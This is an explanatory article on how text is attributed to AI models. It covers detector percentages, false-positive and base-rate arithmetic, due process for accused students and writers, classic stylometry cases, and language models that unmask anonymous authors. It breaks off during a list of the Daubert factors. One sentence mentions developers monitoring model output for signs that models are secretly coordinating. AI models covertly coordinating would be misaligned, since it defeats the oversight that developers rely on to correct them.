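# Error Rates and Due Process in Attributing Text to AI Models

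## What is being claimed when a text is attributed to an AI model?

Attributing a text to AI means judging that some or all of it was written by a language model, a program trained to produce text by predicting which words come next. Some people make that judgement by reading the text. Many rely on an AI-text detector, a program that scores a text for signs that a language model produced it. Both methods are related to stylometry, the older practice of measuring writing style, which scholars have mostly used to infer who wrote a text. Teachers, editors, website moderators and conference organisers now act on such judgements, and some of the people they accuse dispute them. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported on editors who screen submissions with detectors and on writers who call the resulting accusations false.

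*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a typical case. An advanced undergraduate in a biology class hands in an essay with logical arguments, fluent prose and paragraphs that are perhaps a little too orderly. The class rules forbid AI assistance. The instructor pastes the text into a detector, which returns "98% AI-generated". The instructor can mark the essay as usual, talk to the student or report a suspected offence, and the choice should depend on what the 98% is a percentage of.

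The meaning of a detector's percentage varies by product. Turnitin's guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, defines it as the share of the document's ordinary prose that the software has classed as likely AI-generated, so 98% would mean that nearly every sentence was classed that way. GPTZero, another widely used detector, displays its confidence in the label it gives the whole document, and warns users that "100% AI" does not mean that a model wrote every sentence. Pangram, a third company, has changed what its percentage means. Spero (2025), in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, told teachers that a 99% score expressed the company's confidence that AI had generated some portion of the text. Pangram now explains the percentage as the portion of the document that is AI-generated or AI-assisted. The critic Freddie deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram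 is Broken* that many people take "100% AI" for "100% confidence".

The number is not the probability that the student cheated under any of these readings. We will calculate what it does imply about a single essay later, but first we need to establish what someone is claiming when they attribute a text to an AI model.

### From resemblance to misconduct

The weakest claim is that the essay resembles machine text, meaning that it has measurable features that are more common in language model output than in the human writing used for comparison. This claim is about the words on the page, and a detector's score is directly relevant to it. It can be true of an essay written without a model. As Schnell points out, a person writing in a second language may keep to familiar constructions, and technical fields encourage standard phrasing, so both can produce the predictable prose that several early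 detectors associated with machines.

Saying that a model produced an essay is a claim about how the essay was written. The text contains only traces of that process, and two quite different processes can produce the same words.

Naming a particular model is a stronger claim than saying that a machine wrote the text. Models differ, and each model's output changes with its version, instructions and settings. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human writing with the output of eight models, using 14 simple measures of style. A basic statistical classifier distinguished machine from human text with more than 90% accuracy for seven of the models and about 79% for the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B. The eight models had enough in common for most of their output to be identified as machine text, but that does not show which of them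 wrote a given page. Turnitin's report classes text only as likely to come from some large language model, without identifying which one. A teacher seldom needs to know which model was used, but it matters when suspicion falls on a particular model or the company that made it.

The claim that carries consequences is that the student broke a rule. For that to be true, the student, rather than a tutor or translation agency, must have used the model, a rule must have covered that use, and the instructor must not have allowed it. The essay alone can't establish any of this. Schnell observes that authorship and compliance can diverge: one student writes the essay but breaks the rules by getting forbidden help with it, while another runs a permitted grammar tool over a draft and remains its author. Each inference, from resemblance to production, then to a person's actions, and then to a breach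 of the rules, needs its own evidence, and a detector can contribute only to the early ones.

### Mixed authorship

The steps diverge most often when a person and a model both contributed to the text. This mixed authorship, which includes human drafts edited by a model, is probably the normal case. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Pangram staff, cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to modify the user's own text. Student surveys also suggest that mixed authorship is common. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, reports that 94% of UK undergraduates in a 2026 survey used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into their submissions.

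If a student writes one paragraph of a text and a model writes the next, each sentence has one author, and a detector could in principle find where the author changes. Thai and colleagues contrast this with a paragraph that a student writes and a model then paraphrases. The model may have replaced every word, but every sentence still expresses the student's ideas, so no word or sentence has a single author. The researchers' program therefore estimates how much a model has changed the text, rather than who wrote each part. Pangram's version 3.1 likewise labels each stretch of a document as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted, or AI-generated.

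AI detectors sometimes label a text "AI" when a model has only polished a person's writing. Several scientific conferences let the experts who review submissions use a model to correct grammar and smooth the prose, but not to supply content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors mistake this permitted editing for generation. The researchers took reviews from 2017 or earlier, which no modern language model can have written, and had newer models polish them under instructions to preserve the meaning. They discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. In early 2026, Pangram 3.0 labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4% "AI", although both products also offer the label "Mixed". The researchers checked the flagged reviews by hand and found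 that the models had not added new technical content. In those cases the text resembled machine output and a model had produced much of the wording, but the reviewer would have broken no rule.

Pangram's labels depended on the type of help. When the researchers accepted every suggestion from the proofreading tool Grammarly on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". They also machine-translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, to imitate a reviewer who drafts in another language. Pangram labelled at least 1% of these fully "AI", and more for some combinations of language and translator. Reviewers choosing a chatbot have no reason to know that the polishing model also affected Pangram's rate, which was 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% for those polished by Qwen-3-30B.

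Intention is not a reliable guide either. In one example from Saha and colleagues, a human reviewer wrote that a paper's results looked good and asked some questions. A model asked to polish the review, but not explicitly told to preserve its content, returned a version that opened by recommending rejection. Someone who submitted that version would have broken the polishing rule while trying to follow it. A student who takes an outline from a chatbot but writes every sentence alone may hand in an essay that does not resemble machine text, and may still have broken a rule against AI assistance.

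Text edited by a model can show different signs from text generated by one, not just weaker ones. Shan and colleagues found that when models wrote from scratch, their text had a wider vocabulary than human writing and a more even spread of word frequencies. When models edited human drafts, vocabulary widened only slightly and the spread of word frequencies became less even. Good results on wholly generated essays therefore don't show that a detector can handle edited ones.

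"AI-generated" might mean that some machine-produced words survive in the final text, that a model wrote most of the words, or that a model produced the main argument. Schnell argues that whoever assembles a detector's training and test data must choose one such meaning, and that the detector can be very accurate by that definition even when the instructor needs to know something else.

### Counting the errors

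Suppose for now that every text is written by either an AI or a human. In a hypothetical example, an instructor or a large university runs 1,000 essays through a detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The 18 human-written essays that the detector flagged are false positives. The 10 AI-written essays that it missed are false negatives. The other terms are ratios of numbers in the table:

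- The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The base rate is the share of AI-written texts among all those checked: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written: 90 of 108, or about 83%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. Here a flag has a probability of 90% if a model wrote the essay and 2% if a person did, which makes the ratio 45.

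The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags. People often confuse it with the chance that a flagged student is innocent, which is the share of flagged essays that were written by people. In the table, the false positive rate is 2%, but people wrote 18 of the 108 flagged essays, or one in six. An instructor with real essays can see how many the detector flagged but, unlike a reader of the table, cannot see how many of them belong in each row.

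Even for one detector and one set of essays, all of these figures except the base rate can change. A detector gives each text a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it flags the text. Raising the threshold means that fewer human writers are wrongly flagged but more machine text is missed. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited four detectors with this choice in mind. Turnitin also applies a cut-off to the results instructors see, showing an asterisk instead of any figure from 1% to 19% because the company found more false positives in that range. An error rate means little unless it is reported with the threshold, the tool and its date, and the kind of text.

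Whether a label counts as an error also depends on the rule the detector is supposed to enforce. Saha and colleagues count an "AI" label on an AI-polished review as a false positive because the policy they examine allows polishing. Under a policy that bans language models altogether, the same label on the same review would be correct. The errors would instead be the polished reviews labeled "Human", which made up 74.7% of polished reviews with Pangram and 10.5% with GPTZero.

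### What the accused is owed

Due process is the procedure owed to a person before a decision goes against them. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, reduces it to "the right to know why and to respond", and notes that it has spread to many institutions that no constitution requires to provide it. The legal versions are more detailed. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City residents facing the loss of their welfare payments, the U.S. Supreme Court required timely notice with detailed reasons and an effective chance to answer the evidence before payments stopped, though the hearing did not have to resemble a trial. Five years later, the appeals judge Henry Friendly drew up a longer list (reproduced by Ballotpedia) that includes an unbiased tribunal, the right to know the opposing evidence and a decision based only on the evidence presented.

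For students in England and Wales, the nearest equivalent comes from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews their complaints against universities. Under the OIA's *Good disciplinary procedures*, a university should tell the student what the allegation is, provide copies of all the evidence in advance, and give reasonable notice of any hearing. The people who decide the case should have had no earlier part in it and should give reasons for their decision, which the student should be able to appeal. In the biology class, the student would at least learn which essay and which rule are in question, see the detector's report, and be able to respond to it in front of someone other than the suspicious instructor.

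The burden of proof determines who must prove their case. The OIA places it on the university, so the student should not have to disprove the allegation. A writer quoted in Columbia Journalism Review objected to the reverse arrangement, describing the newsletter platform Substack's approach as "guilty until proven human". The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before finding against someone. Criminal courts normally require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts and most university panels ask whether the alleged act more likely than not happened, and the OIA adds that even this lower standard requires evidence, not just a belief that something is likely.

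A detector's threshold is a setting in a program, chosen without knowledge of the particular student. It is easily confused with a standard of proof, which applies to everything the panel has heard, because both mark a point at which suspicion turns into a result. A panel that treats a flag as a finding has let the software company set its standard of proof. The companies themselves advise against this. Turnitin tells instructors not to use its report as the sole basis for action against a student, and the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* quotes David Adamson, an AI scientist at the company: "You, the instructor, have to make the final interpretation."

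### Who stands accused

In education the accused is a student, who can lose a mark, a place on a course or, in serious cases, a degree.

In content moderation, where websites, publishers and conferences decide what to carry, the accused is a writer, who can lose the publication, an account, or a reputation and the work that depends on it. The financial loss can be large. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that Pangram has been credited with helping to sink a lucrative book deal.

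Developers and researchers monitor the text that AI models produce for signs that the models are secretly coordinating. Here the suspect is a model, and after a mistaken finding its developer may restrict, retrain or withdraw it for no good reason, which is a loss to both the developer and the model's users.

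## When does writing style reliably identify an author?

The most famous success in stylometry came from an unusually favourable case. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays under a shared pseudonym, urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree about who wrote most of these Federalist papers, but Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the same 12. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace tried to settle the dispute by counting words.

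### How small differences become large odds

Hamilton and Madison wrote very much alike. In the undisputed Federalist papers, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words tied to a subject didn't help either, since "war" is common in an essay about the armed forces and rare in one about voting, whoever the author is. Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words such as "by", "of" and "to", which carry little meaning and which a writer tends to use at a fairly steady rate on any topic. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in every 1,000 words and Madison about once in 6,000.

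Most words separate the two men far less clearly, so the method has to combine weak clues. Mosteller and Wallace explain how with a simplified example. Suppose Hamilton uses "also" once in 4,000 words and Madison once in 2,000, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a probability of four uses of 0.16% if Hamilton wrote the paper and 1.5% if Madison did, a likelihood ratio of about 10 in Madison's favour. A reader who started out undecided should now put the odds at about 10 to 1 for Madison, while one who started 999 to 1 sure of Hamilton should still favour Hamilton, at about 100 to 1.

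If the words vary independently of each other, we can multiply their ratios. Suppose the same paper has seven uses of "an", where we would expect 12 from Hamilton and 9 from Madison. That favours Madison by about 2.7 to 1. The paper has no "because", which favours Hamilton by 1.1 to 1. The three words together give odds of about 24 to 1 for Madison. Thirty words that each favoured the same man by only 2 to 1 would give odds of about a billion to one.

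The real study used the rates of 30 words, estimated from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. Mosteller and Wallace tested their method on 98 papers of known authorship, treating them as if they were disputed, and the more cautious of their two statistical models attributed every one correctly. They attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison. After they allowed for known weaknesses in the calculation, the odds in his favor were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and next lowest for No. 56, at 800 to 1.

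Mosteller and Wallace distrusted their largest odds. Changing the formula for how word counts vary multiplied the odds for one paper by 22,000. A single "upon", which appeared in the newspaper version of No. 58 but not in the later book, changed the odds for that paper by a factor of about 16. They also allowed for "outrageous events", such as an arithmetical blunder or Madison heavily rewriting a draft by Hamilton. Word counts cannot rule these out, and they thought that even odds of thousands to one might be "a bit extreme".

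Any attribution method can look better than it is if it is tested only on the texts used to build it. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, Mosteller and Wallace used half of the papers of known authorship to pick 20 words that distinguished the two authors. The authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on those papers but only 4.5 apart on the other half, because some of the words had looked useful only by chance.

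### Burrows's Delta

Their full calculation was laborious and designed for two candidates. In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simpler measure called Delta, which works for any number of them and remains a standard tool in literary studies. *More than Word Frequencies* (2012) sets out the procedure:

1. Choose the most frequent words in a collection of texts. Burrows used 150, and *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual range.
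2. Find each word's rate in the disputed text and in each candidate's known writing.
3. Turn each rate into a z-score. To do this, subtract the word's average rate in the whole collection and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies.
4. For each candidate, take the gap between their z-score and the disputed text's z-score on every word, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average the gaps. The result is Delta, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the likeliest author.

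Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates. Rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (+0.5) | 55 (−0.5) | 63 (+0.3) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| by | 6 | 2 | 8 (+1.0) | 7 (+0.5) | 5 (−0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| upon | 2 | 1 | 1 (−1.0) | 1.5 (−0.5) | 3 (+1.0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
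| **Delta** | | | | | | **0.67** | **1.23** |

Candidate A is the more likely author. If we had added up the differences in raw rates, B would have seemed the closer match, with a total of 7 against A's 11.5, because "the" is so common that ordinary variation in it outweighs everything else. *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023) explains that z-scores are used to limit the influence of very frequent words.

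The table also shows that more than half of B's distance is due to "upon". *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) similarly breaks Delta down word by word, so that a scholar can check the result against the text. Choosing the words still needs judgement. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out pronouns and any word found in too few of the texts, since these may depend on the story rather than the author. Mosteller and Wallace had also found pronouns risky.

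### Choosing, rejecting and verifying

One candidate always has the smallest Delta, so the method always names someone. If a third person wrote the disputed text in the example, A would still have a smaller Delta than B. This is harmless in a closed-set problem, where the true author is certain to be among the candidates. Juola (2006), in *Authorship Attribution*, calls the Federalist papers almost a perfect test for this reason, and because the known essays match the disputed ones in period, topic, genre and place of publication. The assumption that the author is on the list is easy to overlook when it is false. The study of Luke's Gospel converts Delta values into probabilities that add up to 100% across the listed candidates, which gives anyone else a probability of zero before any words are counted.

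An open-set problem allows the answer "none of these". It is harder than a closed-set problem because the analyst must decide whether the closest candidate is close enough, as well as which one is closest. The analyst therefore has to set a threshold, and as with a detector, a stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones.

In verification, the analyst has no list of candidates and must decide whether one suspected author wrote a text, or whether the same person wrote two texts. Van Halteren (2019) points out in *Benchmarking Author Recognition Systems for Forensic Application* that a program choosing between two candidates can concentrate on the features that distinguish them, but with only one candidate it cannot tell which of that person's habits are unusual. In van Halteren's test, the program assigned every sample correctly when it had to choose between the novelists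 Iain Banks and Mike Ripley. But when it compared many texts, including a sample from Banks's *Walking on Glass*, with his other novels, several texts by other people scored higher than that sample.

A teacher who compares a suspicious essay with a student's earlier work is attempting verification. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) adapts Delta to this task by adding a sample of "wrong" authors and accepting the essay as the student's if it is closest to the student's writing. The verdict depends partly on which wrong authors are in the sample. A mismatch also doesn't show who wrote the essay, which might come from a chatbot, a parent, or the same student, whose writing has improved.

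### How accuracy falls

In van Halteren's benchmark, error rates depended on the task and the amount of text. Van Halteren tested a 2017 program called FEDERALES on samples from the British National Corpus, a large collection of ordinary British writing. For verification, van Halteren reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the program rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50% on every task.

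| Task | Most text | 500-word sample | 125-word sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two texts a sample came from | 0.06% | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| Verifying that a sample came from a particular text | 1.3% | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Verifying that a sample is by a particular author | 7.5% | about 20.5% | no better than chance |

In the "most text" column, the program compared three 1,000-word test samples, each made up of randomly chosen sentences, with seven known samples, or with 20 when verifying an author. In the other columns, it compared one continuous passage with two known samples. The 26.6% and 42.2% figures are for matching a passage to the text it came from, where shared topic and genre help. Identifying the author across different texts was harder in every column.

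Error rates rose unevenly as the amount of text fell. In author verification with three 125-word samples of random sentences, the rate was 17% to 19% when the program had ten known samples. With seven, it was 41% in one run and 30% in another that used different known samples. A change of genre also affected the results. The program had learned Angela Robertson's style from creative prose and papers on English literature, and when it was given her *Notes for my nephews and nieces*, quite a few texts by other people scored higher than hers. Van Halteren concluded that benchmark results are a poor guide to a real case unless the benchmark's texts resemble those in the case, and that a court should probably not admit this program's results. The same problem had already arisen with other methods.

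Adding candidates makes attribution less reliable, because each one is another chance for a coincidental match. *Stylometry and forensic science* (Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of 39 style markers in which accuracy declined as the number of authors grew. In the best-known large test, Narayanan and colleagues (2012) tried to work out which of 100,000 bloggers had written anonymous posts. According to *Privacy in Social Media* (2018), they measured 1,188 features of each post, including character frequencies, capitalisation and sentence structure, and also tested whether they could match a person across two different blogs. Their first guess was right in just over 20% of cases, where chance would be one in 100,000. When they let the program decline to guess, more than 80% of its guesses were right, but it found only about half as many authors. These results are impressive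 for generating leads, but a first guess that is wrong about four times out of five is very weak evidence against a named blogger without other support.

Changes of genre and the passage of time also reduce accuracy, even for recent methods. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) used stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan fiction site to test whether programs could tell that two texts had the same author. They scored their best program, a language model they had trained for the task, by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of same-author pairs it found with the share of its "same author" verdicts that were correct. On pairs of reviews, it scored 0.89 after training on reviews, but about 0.2 lower after training on stories or forum posts. When one text was a review and the other a forum post, the best score was 0.77, from a version trained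 on a mixture of genres.

The F1 score fell from 0.90 for reviews written within a year of each other to 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. A program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67 if half the pairs shared an author. Scores for stories and forum posts started lower but fell by only about 0.08 over the same period.

In the PAN shared tasks, research teams test their programs on the same texts. The 2022 and 2023 tasks used pairs of texts from different kinds of writing, such as an essay and an email, and results were substantially worse than for pairs of the same kind. Kiefer and colleagues say that earlier research consistently found this too. Published accuracy figures often come from easier conditions. Cammarota and colleagues note that many studies use long texts of similar genre and topic, while forensic cases may involve only a few short ones.

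### What language models have added

Language models have made attribution more accurate, and the newest can sometimes do it without any samples of the candidates' writing. The earlier approach was to show a model samples and ask it to choose an author. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports accuracy of about 85% among ten authors of film reviews and blogs, using Meta's Llama 3, and about two-thirds among hundreds of programmers, with one piece of code from each for reference. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) instead used the probabilities that a model assigned to the words. In verification, this substantially outperformed prompting with models of similar size.

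In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word passages of her writing, and it named her every time. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the outlet's writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of a book, but that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

A much larger study confirmed both findings. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify an author from a single text, with no web access and no list of suspects. One test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a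 subset of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%, even though the list omitted some of the true authors, so a limited set of candidates still helps a model that has already learned a great deal about them.

The model's familiarity with a writer mattered most to whether it could identify them. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer in 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and in none by people it rated 0. It also did better on longer texts, naming the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Its answers were more reliable when it stated higher confidence. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%.

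These models use other clues besides style. In a set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the others. Subject matter accounts for much of Claude Opus 5.5's success with recent papers. It could name an author of 12% of them from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

Some methods depend almost entirely on content. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had models extract facts and interests from posts on the forum Hacker News and search for matching LinkedIn profiles. When they set the threshold so that 99% of the matches were correct, they linked 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method. They had chosen people who openly linked their two profiles, then removed the links, so their subjects were probably easier to find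 than most. An investigator can check such a match by verifying facts such as a job or home town. None of this helps much with a typical undergraduate, who has published little for a model to have learned from.

### Can an AI model be identified like a human author?

The successes suggest that reliable attribution needs a short list of candidates that includes the true author, and plenty of writing from each candidate, of the same kind as the disputed text and from about the same time. The disputed text should be at least several hundred words long, preferably longer. One person should have written it, without heavy editing or an attempt at disguise. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) confirmed that people can make their writing harder to attribute by changing their style, though the effect was smaller than an earlier study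 had suggested. Someone should also have measured the method's error rate on similar texts.

Known writing samples are easier to get from an AI model than from any human author, because anyone with access to the model can generate as many as they like, on the right topic and in the right genre. When the list of possible models is also short, attribution works well. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that a classifier picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words. Formatting alone, such as headings and bold type, gave 73.1% accuracy, but it can disappear when someone pastes the text into a plain document.

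Without a list of candidate sources, accuracy varies widely by company. Desai and colleagues generated texts with 34 models from 11 companies and asked other models to name the source. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right company for at least 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the other eight companies, the best result was 35%.

New model versions also make attribution harder. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. A person's style may drift over ten years, but a company can replace a model in a few months, before anyone has collected samples of its writing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that detection can get worse on text from unfamiliar models, and that attribution methods do not always transfer from one language to another.

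Different companies' models can also write alike. The three strongest models in Desai and colleagues' test attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. This fits Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output, although a model may also default to a familiar name when the style is unfamiliar. Either way, someone who relied on these attributions would blame the wrong company.

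Users can also change a model's style by asking. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. Among 166 users whom it knew well and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real person for 74. Imitations may be less likely to pass a closer comparison with the person's real writing. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompted imitations did not get past verification. Verification requires samples from the person being imitated, and it can rule out that person as the author without identifying which model wrote the text.

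The biology instructor from the earlier example has to distinguish a student who worked alone from one who used any model, with any instructions, and perhaps edited the output. The instructor may have a few of the student's earlier essays, but nobody has known samples that cover everything a student and a model could write together.

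## How did authorship evidence fail, and what did forensic science change?

In July 1991 Tommy McCrossen won an appeal in London, and a graph of the wording of his confession was vital in persuading the judges. The graph was a cusum (cumulative sum) chart. Engineers use such charts in quality control, and Andrew Morton had adapted them to find passages that a second person had added to a text. Defence lawyers used the charts to argue that police officers had inserted incriminating sentences into confessions. Holmes and Tweedie (1995), in *Forensic Stylometry*, list two trials in which cusum evidence appeared later that year, in Leicester and Dublin, and an Irish government pardon in 1992.

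### What a cusum chart plots

Morton believed that everyone has unconscious language habits, such as a fixed rate of two- and three-letter words or of words beginning with a vowel. A change in the rate partway through a text would then reveal a second author. An analyst draws the chart in three steps:

1. Go through the sentences in order, keep a running total of how far each one's length is above or below the average, and plot that total.
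2. Do the same for the number of habit words in each sentence.
3. Adjust the scales, lay one line over the other and look for places where they separate.

In a text with three sentences of 10, 30 and 20 words, the average is 20, and the running total of differences from the average is −10, 0, 0. If half the words in every sentence are habit words, the counts are 5, 15 and 10, and their running total is −5, 0, 0. The second line has the same shape as the first at half the size, so the two coincide once the analyst adjusts the scale. If the middle sentence has only 6 habit words, the second line becomes −2, −3, 0 and the two separate. Morton used no statistical test to decide how large a gap mattered, and insisted that looking at the chart was enough.

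A lawyer could show the lines to a jury and point to the gap. The method seemed to work on a few dozen sentences, and its supporters had many examples of correct results. It was also reasonable to suspect that police had tampered with statements. *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Grant, 2022) describes a police squad in the English Midlands whose officers fabricated evidence. In one case, a test for pen impressions on paper showed that someone had added a one-line admission to a suspect's statement. When the original pads no longer existed, the defence could examine only the wording.

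### What independent tests found

The psychologist David Canter measured how closely the two lines agreed in more than 100 charts, treating a correlation below 0.9 as a sign of mixed authorship. Holmes and Tweedie report that this rule wrongly indicated a second author in 48% of single-author texts and correctly indicated one in only 35% of mixed texts, so it flagged single-author texts at a higher rate than mixed ones. The false positive rate was 29% for uncontested statements and personal accounts, the material most like what courts examine.

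Canter also asked a research assistant who was sympathetic to Morton to judge the charts by eye, without knowing where they came from. The assistant saw mixed authorship in 62% to 68% of the charts, whether the texts had one author or several. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so the judgements provided almost no evidence of mixed authorship.

Weighted cusum, a modified version, replaced visual judgement with a statistical test. *Investigation into the claim of weighted Cusum in authorship attribution studies* (Canter and Chester, 1997) tested it on 63 texts. It flagged three single-author texts as having more than one author and missed all 21 texts that did.

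The cusum technique wrongly assumed that each person has consistent, distinctive language habits. Sanford and colleagues (1994), in *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*, found that these habits varied as much within one person's language as between people. They also differed between speech and writing, yet Morton had compared a suspect's police interview with a letter the suspect wrote years later.

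Morton's successful examples proved little because the analysts already knew the answers. In one, the lines separated at the sentence where another writer had taken over Jane Austen's unfinished novel *Sanditon*. Holmes and Tweedie applied the same criterion to the 23 sentences before that point, all by Austen, and it indicated a change of author there too.

None of this shows that the disputed confessions were genuine, since a worthless method can support a true conclusion. But cusum damaged the reputation of better methods. By 1998, according to Grant, official guidance told prosecutors in England and Wales not to use any linguistic evidence of authorship, and to attack it if the defence did. Prosecutors did not narrow the guidance to cusum until they were preparing a terrorism case that came to court in 2005.

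### A Funeral Elegy and The Cuckoo's Calling

Experts can also go wrong with methods that have some merit. *A Funeral Elegy* is a 1612 poem by an author identified only as "W.S." In 1989 Donald Foster, an English scholar at Vassar College, published a study that considered every known W.S. and every published writer of memorial verse from 1570 to 1630. He concluded that there was a possibility, "perhaps even a strong possibility", that Shakespeare wrote the poem. The attribution later reached the front page of the *New York Times*, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader*, and a scholarly edition of Shakespeare's works included the poem in 1996.

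Other tests suggested that Shakespeare did not write the *Elegy*. Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza, who supervised a student project on Shakespeare's authorship, measured the range of various features in his accepted work, checked whether disputed texts fell within it, and found that the *Elegy* did not. In *So Much Hardball, So Little of It Over the Plate*, Elliott and Valenza (2002) recount that Foster called their figures "worthless" and warned that publishing them would destroy their reputations. They found that the valid criticisms changed their results by about a tenth of one percent.

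In June 2002, after reading an article by the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat, Foster conceded that the poem looked like the work of the dramatist John Ford. Foster had noticed in 1989 that Ford imitated W.S. more keenly than anyone else, but had ruled him out. Ford knew the bereaved family, and Foster thought he would not have deceived them and had no financial reason to suggest that Shakespeare wrote the poem. With Ford excluded, Shakespeare could be the best remaining match without being the author.

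No independent record has settled who wrote the *Elegy*, and Foster wrote that the evidence did not prove Ford's authorship beyond reasonable doubt either. By then the poem had led Foster to a second career in criminology and courtroom testimony. He remarked that courts had long set a higher standard for such evidence than literary journals, but the British courts that accepted cusum had not done so.

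The most famous recent attribution made a smaller claim and was better confirmed. Patrick Juola recounts in Scientific American that a *Sunday Times* reporter asked him for help in July 2013. The reporter had received a tip that J.K. Rowling wrote *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. Juola compared the novel with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with crime novels by three other women. His four tests covered word lengths, the most common words, sequences of characters and sequences of words. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Did Computers Uncover J.K. Rowling's Pseudonym* reports that only Rowling came first or second in every test.

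With four candidates, a writer who had nothing to do with the novel would have about a one in two chance of coming first or second in any one test. If the tests were independent, the chance of doing so in all four would be about one in 16. So the result could multiply the odds that Rowling was the author by about 16 at most, and by less if the tests tended to be wrong in the same cases. In TIME's *J.K. Rowling's Secret*, Juola said that the analysis did not prove she was the author and that he "wasn't that certain at all".

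Peter Millican of Oxford University ran a separate analysis and asked for a second book by each writer. According to *Little Words Help Crack the Cuckoo's Calling Case*, a Harry Potter novel came closer to *The Cuckoo's Calling* than any of the six novels by the other writers, despite the difference in genre. The word counts helped the newspaper's reporters decide to put the evidence to Rowling, who settled the question by admitting that she wrote the book.

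### The Daubert factors

In 1993, while British researchers were discrediting cusum, the US Supreme Court changed how federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under an older rule, the main question was whether other specialists accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* the court told judges to examine its reliability. Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, lists five factors:

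- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its error rate
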